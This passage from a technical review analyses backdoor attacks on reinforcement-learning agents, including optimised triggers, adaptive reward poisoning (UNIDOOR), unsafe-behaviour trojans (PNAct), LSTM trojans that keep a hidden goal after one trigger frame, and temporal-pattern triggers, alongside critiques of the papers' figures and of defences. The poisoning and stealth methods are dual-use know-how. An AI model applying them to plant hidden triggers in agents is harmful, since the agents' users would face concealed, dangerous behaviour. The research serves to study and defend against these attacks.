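This procedure requires the network's gradients, but TooBadRL assumes an attacker who doesn't know the network's structure. An attacker who knows the task could perhaps train a similar policy and run the procedure on that policy instead.

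A more basic problem is that the search runs on a policy that has not yet learned the trojan. It looks for a reading that already pushes a normal policy towards the target action, as a search for an adversarial example would. The later poisoning strengthens this tendency, so the final success rate combines the two effects. As with BadRL's optimised trigger, there is no test of how often an unpoisoned policy takes the target action when given the same reading.

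### How much optimisation helps

The experiments cover nine control tasks, from CartPole to Half-Cheetah, and three learning algorithms: PPO, TRPO (an older, related algorithm) and A2C (a synchronous version of A3C). The main measure is the harmonic mean of attack success and clean performance, where 1 is the best possible score. The table compares ways to set the trigger's value in attacks on PPO. The median, midpoint and maximum come from states the attacker recorded.

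| Task | Optimised | Median | Midpoint | Maximum | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.999 | 0.893 | 0.879 | 0.687 | 0.294 |
| Bipedal Walker | 0.980 | 0.738 | 0.708 | 0.527 | 0.199 |
| Pendulum | 0.971 | 0.892 | 0.904 | 0.692 | 0.258 |
| Hopper | 0.983 | 0.703 | 0.733 | 0.410 | 0.162 |

The optimised value beats the best handmade one by 0.07 to 0.25. Surprisingly, the maximum does worse than the median, though an extreme reading should be easier to distinguish from normal ones. Perhaps extreme readings occur just before a fall, when the policy already strongly prefers some other action. It is also odd that the random column scores far below both the recorded minimum and maximum, since a single random value would often lie between them. If the attacker drew a new value each time, the agent had no fixed trigger to learn, and the comparison isn't fair.

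Choosing which number in the state to change seems to matter at least as much as choosing its new value. On Bipedal Walker and Hopper, triggers in a random position could score below 0.2. Changing more numbers didn't help overall. On Hopper, replacing the whole state raised attack success from 96.7% to 98.2% but lowered clean performance from 100% to 95.8%.

The comparison with earlier attacks is less convincing. TooBadRL's combined score, averaged over the three algorithms, is the highest on all nine tasks, but its lead is below 0.005 on Pendulum, Lunar Lander and Half-Cheetah. TooBadRL also overrides the agent's actions at intervals, so its results can't be attributed to the trigger alone.

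The paper's figures contain several inconsistencies too:

- The introduction quotes the four scores in the "Optimised" column as attack success rates. In the main comparison, TooBadRL's combined scores for the same tasks and algorithm are lower. On Pendulum it is 0.914, which is only 0.01 above the midpoint's score.
- The average success rate for Half-Cheetah is given as 82.9%, but the three results behind it average 73.2%, which is below TrojDRL's 75.2%.
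- BadRL's combined score against PPO on Pendulum is 0.854, although the two figures it combines are 0.809 and 0.820. A harmonic mean can't be higher than both.

Small differences in these results are therefore weak evidence. The large gaps on Bipedal Walker and Hopper are better evidence that a carelessly chosen trigger can ruin an attack.

### A real robot's other sensors

An attacker who can change any number in a simulated state may be able to change only some of them on a real robot. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, the policy of a TurtleBot3 receives a camera image and 36 lidar distances. A printed patch on the floor changes the image, but the lidar still measures the true distances, so m is 0 for all 36 and the same patch appears with different lidar readings each time. The attack trains a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce many versions of the patch,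 so that the policy learns to respond to a range of them. The attacker then prints one, which worked in 83.5% of trials, compared with 43.4% when training used a single fixed patch. On the same robot, BadRL reached 57.0%, TrojDRL 34.5% and SleeperNets 21.3%. The paper attributes the failure of fixed patches to the changing lidar readings, but does not test the attack without lidar. Differences in lighting and viewing angle could explain part of the gap, since training without simulating such differences reduced the full attack's success rate to 56.7%.

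## Target behaviour when actions are continuous

A robot's policy often samples a torque for each joint from a normal distribution, so the probability of any exact torque is zero. An attacker therefore has to decide how close an action must be to the target action a⁺ to count as a success, or define success by what happens to the robot.

Early work did not address continuous target actions. The agents attacked in TrojDRL had only discrete actions, and Rathbun and colleagues converted the continuous actions of car racing, the robot car and Bitcoin trading into lists of options. A target action such as "turn right" was then one option among several, and the agent could match it exactly.

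### How close is close enough

Later papers measure the distance between the agent's action and the target. The l∞ distance is the largest error in any one number, and the l₂ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. If the target is (−1, −1, −1) and the agent outputs (−0.9, −0.95, −1), the l∞ distance is 0.1 and the l₂ distance is about 0.11. The tolerances vary widely:

- Liu and colleagues allow an l∞ distance of 0.01, over a series of four actions.
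- Ma and colleagues allow an l₂ distance of 0.05.
- *Beware Untrusted Simulators* allows an l∞ distance of 0.2.

Suppose a policy has learned the trojan as well as it can, so that under the trigger its mean is exactly a⁺, and each number has a standard deviation of σ = 0.1. One number falls within ε of its target with probability 2Φ(ε/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an l∞ tolerance and d independent numbers, this probability is raised to the power d. For an l₂ tolerance, the chi-squared distribution gives the answer. The table shows the success rate for a single action:

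| Numbers in the action | l∞ within 0.01 | l₂ within 0.05 | l∞ within 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 38.3% | 95.4% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 3.1% | 87.0% |
| 6 | below 0.001% | 0.03% | 75.6% |

With three torques, as on Hopper, the same policy has a success rate of 3% under one published tolerance and 87% under another. If the tester uses the policy's mean action instead of a sampled one, the rate is 100% under all of these tolerances. A success rate for continuous actions therefore means little without the tolerance and the sampling method.

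Simulators complicate this further because they usually clip actions to an allowed range, such as −1 to 1. If the target is −1, every sample below −1 becomes an exact match. A policy with a mean of −1.2 and σ = 0.1 would then output exactly −1 about 98% of the time. Clipping therefore makes extreme targets easier to hit, and researchers have tested these targets most. Ma and colleagues used maximum torques or speeds in all of their single-agent continuous tasks, and *Beware Untrusted Simulators* set every torque to −1 in its MuJoCo tasks. It is much less clear whether an attacker can reliably train a policy to output a moderate, precise torque.

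### Direction and outcome

*When the World Lies* (2026), which studies trojans in learned models of the environment, also reports the cosine between the agent's action and the target. A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The cosine does not measure size, so an action of (−0.1, −0.1) matches a target of (−1, −1) perfectly, even though the weaker torques might do no harm.

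Other papers measure outcomes. *Plan2Cleanse* accepts a trigger for the simulated Ant robot if the return drops by a statistically significant amount, and for the Humanoid if the robot's centre of mass drops suddenly, which indicates a fall. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that trojaned agents typically need at least 10 consecutive malicious steps to fail a MuJoCo task and 7 to fail an Atari game. If misses were independent, an agent that matched the target 92% of the time would have only a 43% chance of matching it on all of ten consecutive steps.

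A trigger can also worsen outcomes without a trojan. In *When the World Lies*, showing the trigger to a Reacher agent with a clean model cut its task success from 81% to 52%, but the cosine stayed near zero. Someone measuring only outcomes would have wrongly attributed the drop to a trojan.

### How UNIDOOR finds a reward

UNIDOOR is Ma and colleagues' answer to their finding that no single fixed reward works across tasks. The attacker adjusts the false reward, r, while the victim trains:

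1. The attacker tracks the agent's clean return and how often it takes the target action when shown the trigger. Both are running averages that give each new result a weight of 1%. The attacker rescales clean return so that 0 is a poor score and 1 a good one.
2. Poisoning starts only after 10 episodes or, on harder tasks, once the rescaled clean score reaches 0.05.
3. At regular intervals, the attacker adds the trigger to a step and sets its reward to +r if the recorded action is close enough to the target and −r otherwise. On some of these steps, the attacker also replaces the recorded action with the target.
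4. The attacker compares both scores with a schedule that rises to 0.97, halfway through training for the trojan and three quarters of the way through for the clean task, and changes r if one of them falls behind.

At first, the attacker raises r by a fixed step when the clean task is on schedule but the trojan is not. Once attack success levels off, the attacker instead halves the search range with each adjustment. Suppose r is 5 and the search range is 1 to 9. If the clean score is behind schedule and still falling, 5 is probably too high, so the range becomes 1 to 5 and r becomes 3. If attack success then falls behind schedule and keeps dropping, the range becomes 3 to 5 and r becomes 4.

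Unlike SleeperNets, UNIDOOR uses the same reward r in every state at a given time. It searches for the best single value, but no single value works for states that need different ones. The published rule for the starting value of r assumes positive rewards. In Pendulum, every reward is zero or negative, and the paper does not explain how the attack starts there.

Replacing the recorded action matters most when actions are continuous. An agent that chose its torques uniformly at random between −1 and 1 would land within 0.05 of an extreme target about once in 2,000 steps with two torques, once in 120,000 with three and once in 50 billion with six. Real policies hit such targets more often because of clipping, but an attacker who only waited for the target action would still rarely get to reward it. UNIDOOR instead writes the target action into the record, adding random noise of up to 0.025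 to each number. If the attacker edits only the record, the step keeps the consequences of the action the agent actually took, much as in inception.

Without this replacement, average attack success fell from 88.8% to 42.1% on three tasks in PyBullet, a physics simulator similar to MuJoCo. Success barely changed on the Gym tasks, most of which have discrete actions.

Loosening the tolerance did not steadily improve the results. The tolerance affects training as well as scoring, because it determines which actions earn +r. Ma and colleagues suggest that a loose tolerance blurs the link between the trigger and the target.

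### Results on control tasks

Ma and colleagues compared UNIDOOR with the reward rules of earlier attacks. The table below covers their single-agent tasks with one trojan at a time. They trained every agent with PPO and averaged the results over three random seeds. The last column shows results for a rule that adds 10 to the reward for the target action. Each cell gives attack success, then the rescaled clean score.

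| Task | Actions | UNIDOOR | TrojDRL's ±1 | Bonus of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Discrete | 98.1% / 99.9% | 98.0% / 99.1% | 99.6% / 96.5% |
| Acrobot | Discrete | 88.5% / 99.3% | 54.7% / 100% | 81.8% / 100% |
| Lunar Lander | Discrete | 91.3% / 96.0% | 41.0% / 99.2% | 87.7% / 88.6% |
| MountainCar | Discrete | 72.6% / 99.0% | 81.0% / 82.6% | 100% / 49.7% |
| Pendulum | Continuous | 82.1% / 100% | 64.7% / 100% | 82.4% / 100% |
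| Bipedal Walker | Continuous | 89.1% / 88.0% | 88.3% / 97.2% | 99.8% / 50.8% |
| Hopper | Continuous | 84.6% / 81.9% | 99.5% / 44.2% | 99.4% / 21.8% |
| Reacher | Continuous | 98.5% / 99.1% | 99.5% / 95.0% | 99.6% / 61.1% |
| Half Cheetah | Continuous | 97.0% / 84.4% | 95.2% / 65.8% | 94.9% / 31.1% |

UNIDOOR's main advantage on the PyBullet robots (the last three rows) is a better clean score. On Hopper, TrojDRL's fixed reward produced a more reliable trojan, but the agent lost more than half of its clean score. On Bipedal Walker, the fixed reward did better overall.

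A fixed reward can work on the PyBullet tasks, since TrojDRL used one and succeeded at least 95% of the time. Switching off UNIDOOR's reward adjustment cut its average success on the same tasks to 1.1%, probably because its starting reward was too small.

The attack was weaker when the victim had finished training. On Bipedal Walker, its success rate fell from 89% to 33%, which Ma and colleagues attribute to trained networks learning new behaviour more slowly. UNIDOOR also alters many steps. In tests on the Gym tasks, Ma and colleagues poisoned between one step in 16 (about 6%) and one in 64 (about 1.6%).

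These results are hard to reconcile with *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, where an adapted TrojDRL did much worse on MuJoCo versions of the same three robots, despite a looser tolerance. The adaptation makes the false reward proportional to the distance from the target, while Ma and colleagues kept the fixed ±1. Its formula also lacks a minus sign, so as printed it would reward the agent for avoiding the target. This is probably a misprint, because SleeperNets, adapted in the same way, reached 99.8% in a simulated intersection task with continuous actions. The low MuJoCo figures are therefore only weak evidence that reward poisoning fails on continuous actions in general.

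Daze also makes its penalty depend on distance. In the main tests, the simulator took control for eight steps per unit of error, so it took over for 16 steps after an error of 2 and for four after an error of 0.5. This lets the agent learn which way to adjust its torques before it ever hits the target. On Hopper, a penalty of one step per unit gave success rates of 25% to 40%, depending on the poisoning rate, while 16 steps per unit gave 86% to 98%.

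Daze also reached at least 99.5% on all three MuJoCo tasks against TD3, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* suggests that TD3 learns the low value of dazed states more directly than PPO does. The tolerance may also matter, because a TD3 policy outputs a single action for each state, so sampling from the policy cannot push the action outside the tolerance.

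### Teaching an agent to be unsafe

The attacker may not care which torques the agent applies as long as it behaves dangerously. *PNAct* studies this aim in safe reinforcement learning, where each step has a cost as well as a reward. The agent should maximize its reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit, which is 25 in the experiments.

A car, a point-shaped robot and a four-legged ant each have to reach a goal while avoiding eight hazards. Five vases also stand in the way, normally at random positions. The trigger is a cross-shaped arrangement of the vases, so the attacker changes the environment instead of falsifying the agent's observations. When the trigger is present, the attacker wants the agent to still reach the goal but stop avoiding the hazards.

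The attacker first trains two guide policies. The unsafe one is trained with ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, and the safe one with an algorithm that respects the cost limit. At every step of the victim's training, each guide outputs an action. When the trigger is present, the unsafe guide's action is the positive sample, which the victim should imitate, and the safe guide's action is the negative sample, which it should avoid. Without the trigger, the roles are reversed.

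For one number x in the victim's action, with positive sample p and negative sample q, the loss with squared errors is

λ(x − p)² − (1 − λ)(x − q)²

where λ sets the balance between imitation and avoidance. If λ is above 1/2, the loss is lowest at

x = p + (p − q)(1 − λ)/(2λ − 1)

With λ = 0.8, p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, this gives x = 0.63. The victim overshoots the action it is meant to imitate and moves further from the one it should avoid. If λ is 1/2 or less and the samples differ, the loss has no minimum, and training pushes the action towards the edge of its range.

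Rewards and costs train the critics but do not appear in this loss. The attack is therefore closer to imitation learning than to reward poisoning, and it suits an outsourced trainer who controls the whole training process.

The table shows results with RCPO, one of three safe algorithms tested, when the attacker used the trigger in about one in ten training episodes. Each cell gives average reward, then average cost, over 100 episodes.

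| Task | Trojaned, no trigger | Trojaned, trigger | Normal RCPO, no trigger | Normal RCPO, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 18.0 / 16.3 | 24.7 / 41.9 | 19.2 / 20.1 | 18.4 / 20.1 |
| Point | 15.9 / 22.6 | 21.7 / 45.9 | 19.1 / 26.2 | 21.2 / 26.3 |
| Ant | 25.1 / 19.7 | 34.3 / 27.8 | 28.8 / 20.4 | 32.4 / 22.0 |

The trigger makes the trojaned agents take riskier routes, which raises their reward but pushes them over the cost limit, so monitoring reward alone would show an improvement. The trigger hardly changes the normal agents' costs, so the control condition from the second section roughly holds.

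*PNAct* counts an attack as effective if the trigger raises the cost to more than 25. It counts an attack as stealthy if the cost without the trigger is at most 25 and the trigger does not lower the reward. Of the 45 combinations of task, safe algorithm and trigger frequency, 40 passed both tests. Four of the five failures came at the lowest trigger frequency, about one episode in 25.

However, the tests are lenient. One Point agent passes both because its cost rises from 24.99 to 25.78, although costs vary by about 30 between episodes. The stealth test compares the trojaned agent only with itself, so another Point agent passes with a clean reward of 15.5, although the normal agent earns 22.5. Four of the nine normal safe agents exceed the cost limit without any attack, so exceeding it is not by itself a sign of tampering.

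### A fixed action, a fixed policy or a violated constraint

These targets give the attacker different kinds of control:

| Target | What the attacker specifies | How a tester can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed action | One action for all triggered states | Distance from a⁺ |
| Fixed policy | An action for each triggered state | Similarity to that policy, or progress towards its goal |
| Violated constraint | A cost limit to exceed | Total cost, compared with a normal agent's |

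A fixed action is the easiest target to define and needs no second policy, but its effect depends on when the attacker shows the trigger. Ma and colleagues argue that this makes the attack flexible. To send a car to a supermarket instead of a hospital, an attacker can change when the triggers appear, while a trojan with a fixed policy would need retraining. But the attacker has to watch the car and needs a separate trigger for each manoeuvre. Planting several trojans at once lowered UNIDOOR's average success from 85% to 68% across all tasks, including multi-agent ones.

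If the target is a fixed policy, the agent chooses its own actions, so the attacker can leave the trigger in place and stop watching. Ma and colleagues list the need for networks with memory as a drawback, but memory is unnecessary if the trigger stays visible, as the vases can in *PNAct*. The unsafe guide in *PNAct* is a target policy. If the target is instead to violate a constraint, only the result is specified, and many different policies would achieve it.

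### What carries over from Atari

The SleeperNets proof applies to continuous actions with a small change, which is to make the false reward 1 for any action within the tolerance. The value of a triggered state is then the probability that the policy chooses such an action, and the optimal policy always chooses one. The proof doesn't cover how the agent finds these actions, and exploration is much harder when the agent sets six torques than when it chooses among four buttons.

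Poisoning rates are much higher than on Atari, but the number of altered steps can be the same because training runs are shorter. The MuJoCo runs in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* lasted 2 million steps, so its 1% rate means about 20,000 triggered steps, the same number Kiourti and colleagues used in each Atari game. On Hopper, Daze reached 95% success with about 5,000 triggered steps (a 0.25% rate) and the strongest penalty.

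## Behaviour that persists after the trigger is gone

In most of the attacks described so far, the target action depends only on the agent's current observation, so normal behaviour returns when the trigger disappears. The SleeperNets theorems guarantee that an optimal agent will perform the clean task optimally in every state without the trigger. An attacker who can show the trigger for only one step therefore controls only one action.

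Yang and colleagues designed their attack to remove this limit. They give the example of a self-driving car whose behaviour changes permanently after the trigger appears in a single frame of its sensor input.

### Four cases that look alike

A brief look at a trojaned agent may show only a trigger and then a long run of bad results. At least four different things could explain it:

| Case | Example | When the wrong actions stop | Does the policy need memory? |
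|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger stays in view | An Atari agent sees a patch in every state until it loses a life | When the patch disappears | No |
| One bad action has lasting consequences | A car merges at the wrong moment and crashes | After one action | No |
| The trigger spans several steps | An opponent makes a particular series of moves | Depends on the attack | Yes, to recognise the trigger |
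| The network remembers the trigger | A robot keeps heading for the attacker's destination | When the memory fades or changes | Yes, to keep responding |

A trojaned policy shows persistence only if it keeps misbehaving after the trigger is gone. The survival times that Kiourti and colleagues report don't measure this, because they inserted the trigger into every consecutive state until the agent lost a life. Their trojaned Breakout agents failed after roughly 20 states, but this doesn't show what would have happened if the trigger had disappeared after one. Frame stacking makes the distinction slightly less clear, because an object that a camera sees for one frame stays in a four-frame input for three more steps.

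In the crash example, the damage lasts even though the policy may already be back to normal. *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives as one reason to attack single actions that one wrong action at a critical moment can be irreversible.

How long a trigger lasts does not determine how long the response lasts. *BehaviorGuard* divides triggers into instant ones, such as a pixel patch, and sequential ones, such as four actions in a row. An instant trigger might change the agent's behaviour for the rest of the episode, while a sequential trigger might cause only one wrong action.

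A direct test for persistence would compare the policy's action probabilities for the same observation in two runs, where the trigger appeared earlier in only one. A policy without memory has to give the same probabilities in both. If they differ, the network has kept some information about the past.

### How one frame can set a lasting value

Yang and colleagues used a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which carries numbers from one step to the next. Each LSTM unit has a cell state c, its memory, and a hidden state h, its output. For a single unit, the update is:

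cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory to keep, and the input gate i sets how much of the new value g to add. The output gate o controls how much of the memory the rest of the network receives. All three gates lie between 0 and 1, while g lies between −1 and 1. The unit calculates the gates and g from the current input and the previous hidden states, using weights learned in training.

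Suppose a unit has learned to open its input gate only for the trigger, which appears at step 12:

| Step | Trigger visible? | Forget gate f | Input gate i | New value g | Cell state c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | No | 1 | 0 | Any | 0 |
| 12 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | No | 1 | 0 | Any | 1 |
| 40 | No | 1 | 0 | Any | 1 |

The cell state is still 1 at step 40, and the network can use it to choose a different route. The weights stay the same throughout, so the effect ends with the episode if the software clears the cell state at the start of each episode, as it normally does.

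In practice, gates come close to 0 and 1 but never reach them. If the forget gate is 0.99 and the network adds nothing to the memory, 37% of the value remains after 100 steps. At 0.9, only 21% remains after 15 steps and almost nothing after 100. A network can hold a value for longer by adding to it, because the gates and g also depend on earlier hidden states.

### One grid, two destinations

In Yang and colleagues' grid world, the agent starts at the bottom, the user's destination is at the top right, and the attacker's is at the top left. The holes move to random positions for each episode, and the agent sees only the squares next to it, so it needs some memory even for the user's task. An LSTM would therefore not look suspicious.

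In one demonstration, an agent crosses the same grid twice. In the run without the trigger, it walks to the top right. In the other run, the trigger, a coloured patch, appears in the agent's view at step 12 and disappears one step later. The agent then turns and walks to the top left.

The attacker trains the agent on two kinds of episode. In normal episodes, the correct destination is the user's throughout. In Trojan episodes, the patch appears at one random step, and the correct destination is the attacker's from then on. In both, the agent gets +1 for reaching the correct destination, −1 for falling into a hole or going to the wrong destination, and 0 at every other step.

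This reward favours a policy with memory. Once the patch has gone, the reward for reaching the top right is +1 or −1, depending on information that is no longer in the agent's observations. A policy without memory would have to respond the same way to identical observations in both kinds of episode.

Before each episode, the attacker picks the trojan version with probability

0.5 + P_c − P_t

where P_c is the agent's current performance in normal episodes and P_t its performance in trojan episodes. If these are success rates of 90% and 60%, the next episode is a trojan one with probability 0.8. If the rates are the other way round, the probability is 0.2. The agent therefore practises whichever task it does worse at. Yang and colleagues expected merging two policies into one network to be hard, because networks tend to forget one task while they learn another.

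They succeeded with most of the network designs they tried, though trojaned agents took longer to learn. For a detailed comparison, they trained a normal and a trojaned agent on the 17 × 17 grid with 30 holes. Both agents had an LSTM layer of 64 units followed by one of 32.

Without the trigger, the two agents reached the user's destination in 94.8% and 93.4% of 1,000 trials on this grid. The paper attributes both figures to "the backdoor agent", so it is unclear which belongs to the normal agent. The ambiguity hardly matters, because a gap of 1.4 percentage points could easily be chance over 1,000 trials.

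The same two agents then crossed grids of other sizes. The table shows how often they reached the correct destination, which is the attacker's in the last column:

| Grid | Holes | Normal agent, no trigger | Trojaned agent, no trigger | Trojaned agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 11 × 11 | 11 | 98.1% | 95.4% | 90.6% |
| 11 × 11 | 22 | 85.6% | 93.9% | 70.1% |
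| 15 × 15 | 15 | 98.6% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| 19 × 19 | 19 | 99.5% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| 23 × 23 | 23 | 99.4% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| 27 × 27 | 27 | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

The trojan works poorly on the smallest grid. Yang and colleagues suggest that the cell states may not have settled when the trigger appears. Crowding could also contribute, because the agent has to turn round in a small space with many holes. The two grids with the lowest success rates under the trigger are also the two most crowded in the table.

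Without the trigger, the trojaned agent's success rate falls on the large grids, reaching 79.5% on the 27 × 27 grid, where the normal agent's is nearly perfect. Falling into holes is unlikely to explain the drop, since the trojaned agent crosses the same grid 99.6% of the time when it has seen the trigger. In most of the failures it probably walked to the attacker's destination instead, although Yang and colleagues don't give a breakdown.

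### Cells that hold the destination

To find out how the network stored the trigger, Yang and colleagues recorded the cell and hidden states of both agents on 27 × 27 grids with roughly 90 to 100 holes. Each agent made 350 runs without the trigger and 350 with the trigger at step 12. The units responded in three ways:

- Impulse response: the value changes sharply when the trigger appears, then soon returns to its normal range.
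- No response: the value doesn't change much.
- Step response: the value moves out of its normal range and stays out for a long time.

Impulse responses appeared in both agents, so the normal agent's network also reacted to the patch, but the reaction faded. Only the trojaned agent had units with step responses, which resemble the cell state that went from 0 to 1 in the table above.

A step response alone doesn't prove that a unit controls the destination. After the trigger, the agent walks in a different direction and sees different parts of the grid, so a unit that only tracked the agent's direction would also show a lasting change.

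Yang and colleagues partly settled this by changing the values of some of these units by hand while the agent was walking. The edits could switch the agent's destination from the user's to the attacker's or back, but did not affect its ability to avoid holes. The units were therefore a cause of the change in destination and not just a by-product of it, which bears on whether a trojaned policy can be said to have a hidden goal.

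Yang and colleagues do not report how often the edits worked, and they compare only one agent of each kind in detail. They saw similar effects in other trojaned agents and conjecture that an LSTM stores long-term information in only a few of its cells.

A step response would also be weak evidence that an agent is trojaned. Yang and colleagues expect that a normal agent would also show one in some grids, for instance if it had to remember to make a long U-turn out of a dead end. They suggest monitoring the cells and resetting any that reach unusual values, but a reset might erase information that the agent needs for its ordinary task.

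### When the memory switches by itself

The persistent behaviour can wrongly start without a trigger patch, as it did on the empty 23 × 23 grid, where the trojaned agent always went to the attacker's destination. Units with step responses left their normal range between steps 23 and 30, and the agent then headed for the top left.

In one triggered run, however, Yang and colleagues saw the value of such a unit drop suddenly at step 20, and the agent failed to reach the attacker's destination. They suspect that an input gate opened or a forget gate closed suddenly. In the example above, a forget gate of 0.05 at a single step would erase 95% of the stored value.

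Most of these accidents happened on grids very different from the training grid. The largest grid in the table is 27 squares wide, while the agent had trained to walk across 17. Yang and colleagues call the sequences of ordinary observations that caused the accidents "unintentional triggers", and suggest that they are also a kind of adversarial example, one that changes the agent's long-term objective instead of a single action.

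The attacker faces a trade-off between precision and recall. Precision is the share of activations that follow a real trigger, and recall is the share of real triggers that activate the trojan. A network that requires stronger evidence before activating the trojan will have fewer false activations but miss more real triggers.

On the 27 × 27 grid, the trojaned agent failed in 20.5% of runs without the trigger. If all of these failures were false activations and the attacker showed the trigger in one run out of 100, only about 5% of activations would be real. The recall of 99.6% would then be of little use to an attacker who wanted to stay hidden.

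Memory also makes false activations more harmful. A policy without memory takes one wrong action if it responds to an ordinary observation as though it were the trigger, while a policy with a persistent trojan may behave wrongly for the rest of the episode. If the chance of a false activation were 0.1% per step, about 4% of 40-step episodes would contain at least one, compared with 63% of 1,000-step episodes.

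In the 2020 version of their paper, Kiourti and colleagues criticise the earlier attack because its unintended activations lower performance even when all inputs are clean, and they claim that TrojDRL avoids this loss. The criticism is accurate, but the two attacks are not directly comparable. TrojDRL is not designed to produce persistent behaviour, so an unintended activation would lower the agent's performance much less. Kiourti and colleagues also tested their agents on the games used in training, whereas Yang and colleagues found most of the unintended activations by changing the environment.

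Yang and colleagues propose three remedies from the attacker's side:

- Train on more varied grids, so that fewer sequences of observations are new to the agent.
- Use an LSTM with peephole connections, which let the gates respond to the cell state directly.
- Give a large negative reward whenever the hidden policy activates without a trigger.

They expect the penalty to improve precision but perhaps lower recall, and think a real attacker might accept this. They suggest all three but report no results for them, and they list improving precision without lowering recall as an open problem.

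### Short triggers and fading memory in two-player games

BackdooRL (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), the attack in which an opponent's moves are the trigger, also depends on memory. The researchers chose LSTM victims so that the opponent could show the trigger briefly and the victim would keep responding afterwards. They trained the LSTM to imitate a program that stores a "triggered" flag and switches policies, because a user who inspected the code would notice the program itself. They expected the LSTM's memory to fade over at most hundreds of steps, so they also trained the hidden policy to lose quickly, which took 12% to 51% fewer steps than standing still. Brief triggers seem less reliable. In a race between two four-legged robots, the victim won 41% of games after a 5-step trigger and 5% after a 100-step one, compared with about 50% without a trigger. However, longer triggers are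 weaker evidence of memory. In the three games with humanoid robots, the fast-losing policy lost after 40 to 63 steps on average, so a 100-step trigger would often still be in progress when the game ended.

### Triggers made of several observations

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) object in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a permanent change in behaviour makes an attack easier to notice, while Yang and colleagues argue that a short trigger makes it harder to notice. Both can be right, because the first argument is about the agent's behaviour and the second is about its input. As a compromise, Yu and colleagues limit the response to a set number of steps.

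Their trigger is a pattern across several consecutive observations. Suppose the agent sees a series of numbers d₁, d₂, d₃, and the trigger is

d₁ − d₂ < 20 and d₃ − d₂ > 10

The series 200, 190, 205 satisfies both conditions, since the differences are 10 and 15. None of the three numbers is unusual, so checking each observation separately would reveal nothing. The agent needs memory to recognise the pattern, whether or not its response lasts.

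This example is so loose that it would often occur by chance. The triggers in the experiments are much stricter. One covers four observations and starts with a rise of 80 to 81.8. If the numbers are the sizes of the jobs in the experiment, which have a standard deviation of 20, about one in 2,300 pairs of consecutive jobs would have a rise in that range, and the complete pattern would be far rarer.

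The victim is a scheduler that assigns 1,000 computing jobs to ten virtual machines. It uses a version of DQN with two LSTM layers and gets a higher reward when jobs finish sooner. An attacker could activate the trojan by submitting jobs of the right sizes, without tampering with the scheduler's observations after training.

During training, the attacker inserts the pattern at random points and replaces each reward r with 1 − r for the next L steps, so worse scheduling earns a higher reward. Genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the false ones do too, and a range check would miss them. The algorithm learns from consecutive steps in order. If it drew single steps at random from its replay memory, as ordinary DQN does, it couldn't learn a pattern that spans several steps.

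Yu and colleagues measure how closely the response matches its intended duration. Their attack persistence rate is

1 − |intended duration − actual duration| / intended duration

A response that should last seven steps but lasts six has a persistence rate of 1 − 1/7, or 86%. The experiments used four triggers, each spanning four to six observations and meant to cause a response lasting three to seven steps. The persistence rate averaged 97.7% across five job arrival rates. In the detailed results, attack success averaged 97.8% and clean performance about 97.5% of normal, but the abstract swaps these two figures.

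The persistence rate may measure the lasting effects of earlier actions as well as memory. Bad scheduling leaves a queue of unfinished jobs, so even a normal policy taking over would receive less reward for a while. Yu and colleagues found that when two attacks came close together, response times rose more after the second because the scheduler hadn't yet recovered from the first. A clearer test would give a normal scheduler the same queue and compare its actions with those of the trojaned one.

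Yu and colleagues limited both the trigger and the response to ten steps in their main experiments because they doubted that their LSTM could retain information for much longer. In a further test, they extended one response to 42 steps, which increased the damage.

### Transformers have a window instead

Little of the work published in 2025 and 2026 seems to test persistence in newer kinds of policy with memory. One exception is Dai and colleagues' attack on Decision Transformers and related models. A Decision Transformer learns from stored episodes to predict the next action from a window of recent states, actions and desired returns. The attack alters a model after training, so it shows what such a model can do, but not that an attacker could plant the same behaviour during online training.

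In the persistent version, the trigger appears in one state, and the model should then output the target action for the next k steps. The table shows the harmonic mean of attack success and clean performance on three simulated robots:

| k | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.922 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.898 | 0.965 | 0.876 |
| 10 | 0.847 | 0.954 | 0.928 |
| 15 | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.973 |

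The scores fall only slightly between k = 0 and k = 15. However, the target is the maximum value for every part of the action, which is easy to learn. When Dai and colleagues separately tested a simpler version of the attack on Walker, it succeeded 99% of the time with this target but only 11% of the time with a target of zero.

The mechanism also differs from the one Yang and colleagues describe, in which an LSTM has to store a value because it never sees the old observation again. A transformer receives the triggered state again at every step until that state leaves the window. Dai and colleagues give a limit of fewer than 20 steps, after which the trojan switches off. The window is more like a longer stack of Atari frames than an LSTM cell, which could in principle hold a value indefinitely.

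### Memory in the agent or in the state

*Plan2Cleanse* describes attacks like BackdooRL without mentioning memory in the policy. It divides states into normal ones, where the trojan is inactive, and triggered ones, where it is active. The policy plays to win in normal states and to lose in triggered ones. Since the state includes the trigger's status, the policy is Markovian and needs no record of the past.

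Including the trigger's status in the state is mathematically sound, but a real agent does not observe that status. Yang and colleagues also include it in their formal model's state, but hide it from the agent. The LSTM has to infer the status from earlier observations and store it, so the stored value can be wrong. On the empty 23 × 23 grid, the true status was "no trigger" throughout, but the agent's cells held a value associated with the trigger. To predict what the agent will do, the formal state must include the agent's memory as well as the state of the environment.

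*Plan2Cleanse* proposes a kind of defence that tries out possible futures in a simulator. A tester who returns the simulator to an earlier point also has to restore the agent's cell states from that point. Otherwise, an agent that has already seen the trigger could carry its response into a test where the trigger never appeared, or lose the response before the tester could see it.

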